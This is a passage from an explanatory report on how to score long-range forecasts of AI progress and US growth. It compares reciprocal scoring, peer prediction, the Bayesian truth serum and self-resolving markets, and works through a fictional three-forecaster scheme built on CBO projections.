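Suppose two panels forecast how many of 100 kinds of office work AI will do as well as a professional by 2035. The first panel's median is 40, the second's is 42, and the true answer turns out to be 80. A typical member of the first panel says 41, and a dissenter says 75. The table gives these two forecasters' squared errors against three targets, including the median of a panel that meets in 2030, after some of the faster-than-expected progress has become visible.

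| Forecast | Other panel today (42) | Panel in 2030 (65) | Outcome (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1 | 576 | 1,521 |
| 75 | 1,089 | 100 | 25 |

Reciprocal scoring gives the typical member an almost perfect score and the dissenter a terrible one, even though the dissenter was much closer to the truth. Adding more panels wouldn't help if their members had all read the same papers and made the same mistake.

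Scoring forecasters against another panel's forecasts distorts what they report. Suppose a forecaster believes the answer is 75 but expects the other panel to say 42. If the forecaster cares equally about the truth and the prize, the best report is 58.5. If the prize matters three times as much, the best report is about 50. The organisers may therefore never learn that someone believed 75.

Karger and colleagues reply that when the forecasters on a panel have strong records, assuming they are biased is no longer a winning strategy. This defence is reasonable for subjects on which the panel has been accurate. But in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters underestimated AI progress even more than the experts did. Someone scored on how closely they match superforecasters on AI might therefore score better by forecasting less progress than they expect.

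A panel may also settle on a conventional answer because it is easy, such as 2% growth or a 50% chance for an unfamiliar yes-or-no question. To prevent this, Karger and colleagues would require visible contributions to team discussions and give prizes for good explanations. They would discourage collusion by keeping team membership anonymous or using more than two panels. These measures should reduce laziness and collusion, but they can't correct an honest mistake that everyone makes.

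In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues call intersubjective scores a "silver standard" and recommend treating them warily. They would trust these scores only where using them makes forecasts less noisy or less biased, or helps predict checkable outcomes. They also propose pairing every long-run question with a reciprocal one, which asks forecasters to predict another panel's answer, so that they get feedback within days. This feedback would teach forecasters what the panel thinks, but it would teach them about the future only to the extent that the panel is right.

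### Peer prediction

Two older methods try to get honest answers without simply rewarding the most common one. As an example, each member of a large panel might be asked whether AI is about to speed up economic growth. They all start by giving a speed-up a 20% chance, and then each looks at private evidence. If a speed-up is coming, the evidence points to yes for 80% of the panel. If not, it points to yes for 20%.

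By Bayes' rule, a member whose evidence points to yes now gives the speed-up a 50% chance and expects 50% of the others to have evidence for yes. A member whose evidence points to no gives it a 6% chance and expects 24% of the others to have evidence for yes.

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, uses this difference. The organiser treats each member's answer as a forecast of what another member will say, and pays for accuracy under a proper scoring rule. A yes counts as a 50% forecast that the other member says yes, and a no as a 24% forecast. With the Brier score, a member with evidence for yes expects a penalty of 0.25 for an honest answer and 0.32 for a false one. For a member with evidence for no, the figures are 0.18 and 0.25. Each member therefore does best by answering honestly if everyone else does.

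The organiser needs to know the shared starting belief and how people will update it, which is unrealistic for a subject as disputed as AI. The method also has equilibria in which the answers carry no information. If the whole panel says no regardless of the evidence, each member's penalty is 0.06, which is lower than anyone can expect from answering honestly.

People do find such equilibria. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds. They soon coordinated on false answers that paid more, while a group on fixed pay was more honest. But the experiment makes fixed pay look better than it would for long-range forecasts. Telling the truth in this game took no effort, whereas a long-range forecast takes a lot of work, which fixed pay gives people no reason to do.

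### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, doesn't require the organiser to know the starting belief. It asks people for their own answer and for the share of the panel they expect to give each answer. Someone who gives answer k scores

log(sₖ / gₖ) + w Σ sⱼ log(pⱼ / sⱼ)

where sₖ is the share of the panel that gives answer k, gₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and pⱼ is this person's own prediction for answer j. The organiser chooses the positive weight w. The second part is a log score for predicting the shares, and its maximum is zero. The first part rewards answers that are more common than the panel predicted.

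In the example, members with evidence for yes predict that 50% will say yes, and the others predict 24%. If the speed-up is coming, 80% say yes, and the geometric mean of the predictions is 43%. A member who says yes then earns log(0.80/0.43) = 0.62. The table gives the first part of the score for each answer.

| Answer | Score if 80% say yes | Score if 20% say yes | Average expected with evidence for yes | Average expected with evidence for no |
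|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.62 | −0.31 | 0.15 | −0.26 |
| No | −1.00 | 0.13 | −0.44 | 0.06 |

Both kinds of panel member expect to score higher by answering honestly. Each expects their own answer to be more common than the rest of the panel predicts, because they treat their own evidence as a sign of what others have seen.

A correct minority can do well under this rule. If 40% of the panel give an answer and the geometric mean of the predictions was 30%, those people score log(0.40/0.30) = 0.29. But a lone dissenter still loses. If 1% give an answer and the geometric mean of the predictions was 5%, the score is log(0.01/0.05) = −1.6. The rule also can't detect an error in the evidence that everyone relies on.

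The truth serum has uninformative equilibria too. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, each person scores zero. With w = 1, the panel's scores always add up to zero, so an honest panel scores no more in total than one whose members all say yes without thinking.

The original version of the truth serum needs a large panel, a fixed list of answers and a shared starting belief. Lehmann finds signs that these assumptions failed when Zhou and colleagues used the method for long-term energy prices in 2019. Experts who expected one price to rise by 11–25% or by more than 50% would have received high scores, while those who expected 26–50% would have received negative ones. A sensible scoring method would not give forecasts on both sides of a range higher scores than forecasts within it. In most experiments on the truth serum, researchers also just told participants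 that honest answers would earn the most, so the experiments mainly tested whether participants believed the claim.

Another method, choice-matching, pairs a long-run question with a short-run one that will resolve. Each forecaster's reward depends on their own short-run score and on the average short-run score of everyone who gave the same long-run answer. This encourages people to report their true long-run view only if they think those who share it also make the best short-run forecasts. That may not hold for AI. In the AI Digest survey about 2025, respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as the rest, so misreporting their long-run view would have reduced their reward very little.

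### Predicting a better-informed panel

A panel that meets in 2030 can read today's forecasts and the reasons for them, and it will have seen several more years of AI progress, both of which affect the score.

Forecasters who expect the later panel to know everything they know, and to reason well from it, should expect its estimate to equal their own on average. A rational forecaster's revisions are unpredictable for the same reason. In the growth example, the person who believes 4% expects today's other panel to say about 3%, because its members haven't seen the private estimate. If the person publishes the estimate and a later panel takes it into account, the expected answer is 4%, and the person no longer has a reason to lower the forecast towards 2%.

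Srinivasan and colleagues build a prediction market on this idea. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. If the last forecast is r, someone who moved the market from q₀ to q receives

r log(q / q₀) + (1 − r) log((1 − q) / (1 − q₀)).

A forecaster who moves the market from 20% to 30% earns 0.19 if the last forecast is 60% and loses 0.08 if it is 10%. The last few forecasters get a flat fee instead of a score, because they could otherwise profit by misleading whoever comes next. In an example from the paper, a forecaster believes the probability is 49% but could plausibly have seen evidence for 99%. If they falsely report 99% and the next forecaster, who has little information, accepts it, the two will agree on a confident answer, and the first will score far better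 than they would have by reporting honestly. The effect of the lie mostly disappears once enough other people have added independent evidence.

The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, start from the same belief and have evidence that is independent given the outcome. Each person's evidence must also be at least slightly informative but never decisive. The independence assumption is doubtful for AI because forecasters watch the same benchmarks and read the same announcements. Ten more forecasters may therefore add little more information than one or two would.

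Everyone repeating the same forecast is again an equilibrium, but here only the first person could earn anything, because nobody else moves the market. If the market pays each person according to the forecast made a fixed, even number of steps later, there is a worse equilibrium in which people could alternate between 0% and 100% and receive infinite payments. Paying everyone according to the last forecast avoids this.

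The paper is purely theoretical. Lehmann describes two experiments with simpler self-resolving markets. In Ahlstrom-Vij's experiment, these markets were as accurate as ordinary markets at guessing the share of black balls in an urn, but many participants failed a test of whether they understood the rules. In an experiment by Slamka and colleagues, which had only 78 participants, the self-resolving markets did slightly worse than ordinary ones.

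Even if such a market works perfectly, its last forecaster knows only what people know when it closes. A market that lasts a week can combine scattered information about AI, but it can't correct a mistake that all the available evidence supports. A panel in 2030 could, because it would have new evidence. In the example about office work, the dissenter beats the typical member if the later panel's median is above 58, the midpoint of their two forecasts. The median would need to rise 16 points from 42, less than half the distance to the true answer of 80. If AI's progress still looked ordinary in 2030 and the surprise came afterwards, the typical member would again get the better score despite being further from the truth.

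AI forecasters already use later panels to resolve questions. LEAP's future panelists will resolve some of its questions, and in the 2025–2026 survey of economists, respondents forecast which scenario a panel would choose in 2030.

The ministry could also combine the two kinds of score. Atanasov and colleagues tried this in 2023 on data from two past tournaments, scoring resolved questions against the outcomes and open ones against other people's forecasts. According to Lehmann, the combined score was better than past accuracy alone at identifying who would be most accurate overall, though in one tournament the score against other people's forecasts barely predicted accuracy. The combined score's advantage was greatest when few questions had resolved. The ministry would therefore rely on other people's forecasts most in the early years, when it is hardest to tell whether they all share a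 mistake.

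## A scoring scheme for AI capability and growth forecasts, worked through

The finance ministry can now combine these methods into one scheme for scoring forecasts of average US real GDP growth over 2026–2035 and of AI capability in 2035. In this illustrative scheme, the three forecasters and the outcomes are fictional, but the official growth projections and their track record are real.

### Which tools carry over from return forecasting

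| Tool | Does it transfer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a forecast into parts | Yes, if the scorer scores each part | The parts of a stock return add up by definition, while the parts of AI's effect multiply and are harder to measure |
| Historical average as the baseline | For growth, but not for AI | Growth has a long history, and AI measures have a few years |
| Ranking across assets | As a side test | Ranking industries or tasks tests a forecaster's account of AI but not the level of growth |
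| Long back-tests | For ordinary growth only | No past decade had advanced AI |
| Range coverage | No | Forecasts of AI-driven growth differ so much that almost any outcome falls within their range |

A stock return splits into yield, growth and the change in valuation. For AI, the matching parts are capability, adoption and the effect on output:

gain in output ≈ share of work AI can do × share of that work firms give it × saving on that work.

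If AI can do 40% of all work by value, firms use it for half of that, and it cuts the cost of the work it does by a quarter, output rises by about 5%. Over ten years, that adds half a percentage point a year to growth. If AI turns out to be able to do 80% of all work, but firms use it for only a quarter of that, the growth forecast is still exactly right, although two of its parts were each wrong by a factor of two.

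Scoring the parts also saves time. Karger and colleagues cite estimates of AI's contribution to annual productivity growth ranging from 0.07 to 1.3 percentage points. If decade-average growth has a standard deviation of 1 point, the more accurate of the lowest and highest estimates would score better after one decade only about 73% of the time. Data on adoption and cost savings could distinguish them much sooner.

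But the multiplication leaves out feedback. In some of the models that Karger and colleagues review, AI automates research as well as production, so growth speeds itself up. People who forecast explosive growth usually have this feedback in mind, so the ministry shouldn't make all forecasters use the same formula.

The historical average growth rate needs adjusting before it can serve as a baseline. The US economy has grown about 3% a year since 1948, but only about 2% a year since 2000. Part of the slowdown comes from slower growth in the labour force, which demographers can forecast reasonably well. A good baseline therefore combines a labour force forecast with past growth in output per worker. For AI capability, the best available baseline is crude, such as assuming no further change.

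The ministry would learn more from a ranking of industries than from a ranking of countries. The AI researcher could rank 20 industries by their expected productivity growth to 2030, and the scorer could compare that ranking with the industries' order over the previous decade. A good result would support the researcher's account of how AI affects the economy, years before anyone knows growth to 2035. Forecasters could also rank tasks by when they expect AI to master them.

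Back-tests work better for growth than for AI. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2021) tested statistical forecasts at horizons of up to 50 years. For growth in GDP per person, the 68% intervals from several models contained the outcome about 68% of the time in the median country, but the results differed considerably between countries. Some of those differences must be luck, because even 150 years of data contain only three separate 50-year periods. The result is good support for using such models as a baseline for ordinary growth.

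### Official growth projections and their record

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares economic forecasts for the US Congress. In *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), CBO projects that real GDP will grow by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. In a summary (2026), it projects growth of 2.2% in 2026, so the average for 2026–2035 is also about 1.8%. These projections already include some benefit from AI. According to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, CBO expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. AEI also reports that the Trump administration expects the economy to grow by 3.0% a year.

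CBO (2023) compared its past forecasts with those of successive administrations and with the average of about 50 private forecasts. The figures below cover five-year growth forecasts made from 1979 to 2018 and are in percentage points a year. A positive average error means the forecasts were too high.

| | CBO | Administration | Private forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
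| Average absolute error | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Root mean square error | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

In an earlier edition, CBO (2017) noted a tendency to overestimate economic trends over the longer term. The evidence of this in growth forecasts is weak. The 40 forecasts cover fewer than nine separate five-year periods, so the average error of 0.2 points has a standard error of nearly 0.4. The ministry therefore has no good reason to subtract 0.2 points from CBO's current projection.

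The larger misses came from lasting changes in productivity growth. Output per hour grew by 2.8% a year in the 25 years before 1974, and then by about 1.5% a year until the mid-1990s. It grew by more than 3% a year for nearly a decade from 1997, and by 1.4% a year from 2006 to 2022. Forecasters in the 1970s were too optimistic because they expected the old trend to continue, and in the late 1990s they were too pessimistic. CBO notes that such shifts are easy to identify only several years after they happen.

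This record stops at five years. Before 1992, CBO published forecasts only six years ahead, and the private survey covers just seven. The review also compares forecasters only with one another, so it doesn't show whether any of them beat a simple baseline such as the historical average.

The baseline also needs a spread. In 2023, CBO gave a two-thirds chance that five-year growth would fall within about 1.2 points of its forecast. The ten-year range would be about 0.85 points either side if errors in the two halves of the decade were independent, and would stay at 1.2 if they were always equal. The productivity shifts lasted a decade or more, so the ministry chooses a standard deviation of 1 point, which makes its official baseline N(1.8, 1.0).

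For a second baseline, the ministry can use the statistical model from *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2022). It models growth in many countries together and produces a probability distribution for the next 100 years. Using many countries makes the forecasts more precise than using each country's own history, but the 100-year ranges are still very wide. The model forecasts GDP per person, so the ministry would have to add a population forecast. Someone should run it and deposit the output before the forecasts come in, because choosing the settings later would make it easy to help or hurt a particular forecaster.

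CBO's projection is also an imperfect baseline because CBO has to assume that current laws will mostly stay the same. Congress passed a large stimulus in February 2009 and another in March 2021, both shortly after CBO published its forecast. Private forecasters could account for expected legislation. A forecaster who correctly expects a tax cut might therefore beat CBO without knowing anything about AI.

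### The record for each question

Morgan (2018) observes in *Uncertainty in long-run forecasts* that people often predict a single value without saying how uncertain they are. A single value is fine for the position of Venus in 2100, but not for GDP. The ministry therefore asks for full probability distributions and records the following before anyone forecasts.

| | Growth | AI capability |
|---|---|---|
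| Forecast date | 31 October 2026 | 31 October 2026 |
| Outcome | Average annual growth in US real GDP from the fourth quarter of 2025 to the fourth quarter of 2035 | The scenario that best matches AI in December 2035: slow, moderate or rapid |
| Forecast | A full probability curve, and the chance of growth above 5% | A probability for each scenario |
| Source and vintage | Both GDP levels from the Bureau of Economic Analysis release current on 31 December 2037 | A vote of the LEAP expert panel, using the 2026 wording |
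| Fallback | The agency that takes over the accounts, then the International Monetary Fund | A new panel that a named university recruits by the same rules |
| Baselines | CBO's projection; the statistical model | Economists' average probabilities for 2030 |
| Main scoring rule | CRPS | Ranked probability score |
| Interim result | Growth to the fourth quarter of 2030, from the release current on 31 December 2031 | The same vote in December 2030 |
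| Weight in the total | Two-thirds | One-third |

The growth rate is a geometric average, meaning the constant yearly rate that would produce the same total growth. CBO also uses geometric averages in its reviews.

The three AI scenarios come from the survey by Karger and colleagues, who wrote them for 2030. The ministry also uses them for 2035, so that the interim and final votes apply the same standard. In the survey, a capability counts only if AI provides it as cheaply and reliably as "humans today", so the record has to define that phrase as people in 2026. With three options there may be no majority, so the scenario with the most votes wins. Rapid is the highest category, so a forecaster who expects AI to go far beyond it can't get extra credit.

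The economists' probabilities for 2030 are a deliberately weak baseline for 2035, because using them assumes that five more years make no difference. A forecaster who scores worse than this baseline has added nothing to a survey that was already public.

The projection in CBO (2026) uses economic data up to 3 December 2025, whereas the forecasters will have seen figures for the first half of 2026. This gives them only a small advantage, since a one-point surprise in a single year changes the ten-year average by 0.1 points.

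### Three forecasters

The forecasters are called Trend, Moderate and Explosive after their views. The AI rows give the probabilities of the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios.

| | Trend | Moderate | Explosive | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2026–2030 | N(2.0, 1.0) | N(2.5, 1.0) | 95% N(2.0, 1.0), 5% N(6, 2) | N(1.9, 1.2) |
| Growth, 2026–2035 | N(2.0, 0.7) | N(3.0, 1.0) | 90% N(2.0, 1.0), 10% N(8, 3) | N(1.8, 1.0) |
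| AI in 2030 | 40%, 50%, 10% | 20%, 60%, 20% | 15%, 50%, 35% | 38.6%, 47.4%, 14.0% |
| AI in 2035 | 20%, 50%, 30% | 5%, 45%, 50% | 5%, 25%, 70% | 38.6%, 47.4%, 14.0% |

Trend's ten-year curve is narrower than its five-year one because Trend assumes that surprises in the two halves of the decade are independent. Moderate's average for the decade matches the administration's 3.0%. Under Explosive, ordinary growth is still by far the most likely outcome, and growth above 5% has only about a 9% chance.

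The ranked probability score is the CRPS for ordered categories. If F₁ is the probability of the slow scenario and F₂ the probability of slow or moderate, then

score = (F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)²

where O₁ is 1 if the panel picks slow, and O₂ is 1 if it picks slow or moderate. Otherwise they are 0. Lower is better. When the panel picks rapid, a forecaster who expected moderate progress gets a better score than one who expected slow progress, whereas the log score would treat them alike.

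The two scores have different units, so the ministry divides each by a constant before adding them. Each constant is the baseline's expected score if its own probabilities were right, which is 0.56 for ten-year growth, 0.68 for five-year growth and 0.36 for AI. Fixing these constants in advance keeps the total proper.

### The reports for 2030 and 2035

By the end of 2030, the economy in the example has grown by an average of 2.6% a year, and the panel picks the moderate scenario. In December 2035, it picks the rapid scenario. In one version, growth falls to 1.8% a year after 2030, and the ten-year average is 2.2%. In the other, growth rises to 9.5% a year, and the average is 6%.

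| | Trend | Moderate | Explosive | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2030 report** | | | | |
| Growth of 2.6% | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| AI: moderate | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Weighted total | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| **2035 report** | | | | |
| AI: rapid | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Growth, if 2.2% | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Weighted total, if 2.2% | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 1.18 |
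| Growth, if 6% | 3.61 | 2.44 | 2.87 | 3.64 |
| Weighted total, if 6% | 4.75 | 3.11 | 3.48 | 5.12 |

Moderate leads on both questions in the 2030 report, but the lead is very weak evidence. On the log score, the growth result favours Moderate over Trend by odds of 1.19 to 1, and the AI result by 1.2 to 1. Even if the two were independent, the combined odds would be only 1.4 to 1. The interim report is also the same in both futures, so the ministry can't use it to tell which one is coming. If growth then slows, Moderate finishes last of the three.

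The 2030 scores don't count towards the 2035 total. The years 2026–2030 already make up half of the ten-year growth average, so counting them again would reward the same luck twice.

With growth of 2.2%, Trend has the best growth score but Explosive has the best total. Trend gave the rapid scenario only 30%, and it loses more on that forecast than it gains on growth. Trend would have the better total only if growth had a weight above 86%. A ministry that wants advice about growth should therefore read the growth score first and use the total only for awarding prizes.

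The choice of scoring rule also matters. The next table ranks the three growth forecasts from best to worst under each rule, with scores in brackets. The last rule, the threshold-weighted CRPS, counts only the part of the forecast above 5% growth.

| Scoring rule | Growth of 2.2% | Growth of 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error of the median | Explosive (0.07), Trend (0.20), Moderate (0.80) | Moderate (3.00), Explosive (3.87), Trend (4.00) |
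| CRPS | Trend (0.19), Explosive (0.30), Moderate (0.48) | Moderate (2.44), Explosive (2.87), Trend (3.61) |
| Log score | Trend (−0.60), Explosive (−1.04), Moderate (−1.24) | Explosive (−4.5), Moderate (−5.4), Trend (−16.9) |
| CRPS above 5% | Trend and Moderate (0.00), Explosive (0.02) | Explosive (0.86), Moderate (0.98), Trend (1.00) |

Explosive has the lowest absolute error when growth is an ordinary 2.2%, even though it gave a boom a 10% chance. Absolute error depends only on the median of the forecast and ignores the rest of the distribution. The 10% chance of a boom raises Explosive's median slightly, to 2.13%, which happens to be close to the outcome.

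When growth is 6%, Moderate does better on the CRPS, which rewards probability placed close to the outcome, while the log score favours Explosive by about 2.4 to 1. The ministry chose the CRPS in advance, so Moderate has the better growth score.

Skill also depends on the baseline. With growth of 2.2%, Trend's CRPS is 37% better than the CBO projection's. Against a baseline of N(3, 1), which someone might base on average growth since 1948, the improvement would be 61%. Changing the baseline doesn't change the forecasters' ranking, but it can make the same forecast look much better.

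### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a growth forecast can affect what it predicts. If a finance ministry publishes a high probability of an AI boom, voters may worry about their jobs and lawmakers may restrict AI. If that prevents the boom, the forecaster gets a bad score because people acted on the forecast.

This can also break a proper scoring rule. Say a boom has a 40% chance if nobody forecasts one, and every 10 points of published probability p lower the true chance q by 5 points:

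q = 0.4 − 0.5p.

An accurate forecast has to be right after people have read it, so p must equal q, which happens at 27%. But the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and the forecaster can now influence both terms. The score is lowest, and therefore best, at p = 32.5%, which pushes the true chance down to about 24%. Exaggerating the warning makes the forecast less accurate but the outcome more predictable, and up to p = 32.5% the gain in predictability outweighs the loss of accuracy.

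The incentive can also run the other way if a forecast attracts investment and makes a boom more likely. Suppose the chance starts at 10% and rises by 3 percentage points for every 10 points of published probability. The accurate forecast is then about 14%, but the forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by publishing 0%.

Scorers can sometimes separate the effect of a policy adopted after the forecast from the rest of the error. In its review of 2025 budget projections, CBO (2026) reports the errors with and without customs duties, which tariff increases had raised. Its January 2025 projection of the deficit was $101 billion too high with the duties included and $13 billion too low without them. CBO could separate the two because the accounts list customs revenue on its own line. They have no line for the effect of an AI law on GDP, so a scorer would need an economic model to estimate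 it, and the forecasters would probably disagree about the model.

Asking for forecasts under each policy helps only if the ministry does not use the answers to choose a policy. Karger and colleagues asked respondents how six policies would affect GDP and the share of people in the labour force, and whether they supported each policy. If a government used such forecasts to choose a policy, nobody could score the forecasts for the policies it rejected. An adviser who dislikes a policy could then forecast a disaster under it without risking a bad score.

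In theory, a lottery solves this. The ministry could choose the policy that looks worse 5% of the time and multiply the adviser's score by 20 whenever it does. Honest forecasts for both policies would then give the adviser the best expected score, but no government is likely to choose its AI policy this way.

The ministry could also keep some forecasts sealed until 2035. Nobody would act on them, so they couldn't change the outcome, and a proper scoring rule would remain proper. But the ministry couldn't use sealed forecasts to make decisions, so it would need additional forecasters to produce them. Their scores would help the ministry judge forecasting methods, but not the effect of its own advisers' published forecasts.

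### Forecasters who expect nobody to check

The scheme's final growth figure arrives at the end of 2037, more than eleven years after the forecasts. At an interest rate of 4%, a $10,000 prize payable then is worth about $6,400 today. If a forecaster thinks the scheme has a one-in-three chance of surviving that long, the prize is worth about $2,100 to them, enough to pay for a few days of work.

An honest forecast still gives the best expected prize, however small the prize, but other motives matter more as it shrinks. A dramatic forecast may bring newspaper interviews next week, and a cautious one may please an employer. Forecasters who expect nobody to check can also skip the research and repeat a familiar number.

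Selective checking is worse, because it distorts even the forecasts of people who care only about their score. Suppose a forecaster believes that a boom has a 10% chance. They expect a 90% chance that someone will check the forecasts if a boom happens, but only a 30% chance if growth is ordinary. As with selective annulment, the best report under the Brier score is then

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%.

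The ministry can reduce this problem by putting the prize money in a trust and naming an institution that must publish the scores whatever happens. An organisation that already checks its own forecasts is a better choice than a new research project. CBO, for example, reviewed its forecasts in 2017, 2023 and 2025, and the latest review added the Survey of Professional Forecasters to the comparison (CBO 2025). Paying part of the prize after the 2030 report would also help, but it would encourage people to put most of their effort into the five-year forecasts. These measures will not motivate a forecaster who expects AI to have made money worthless by 2037.
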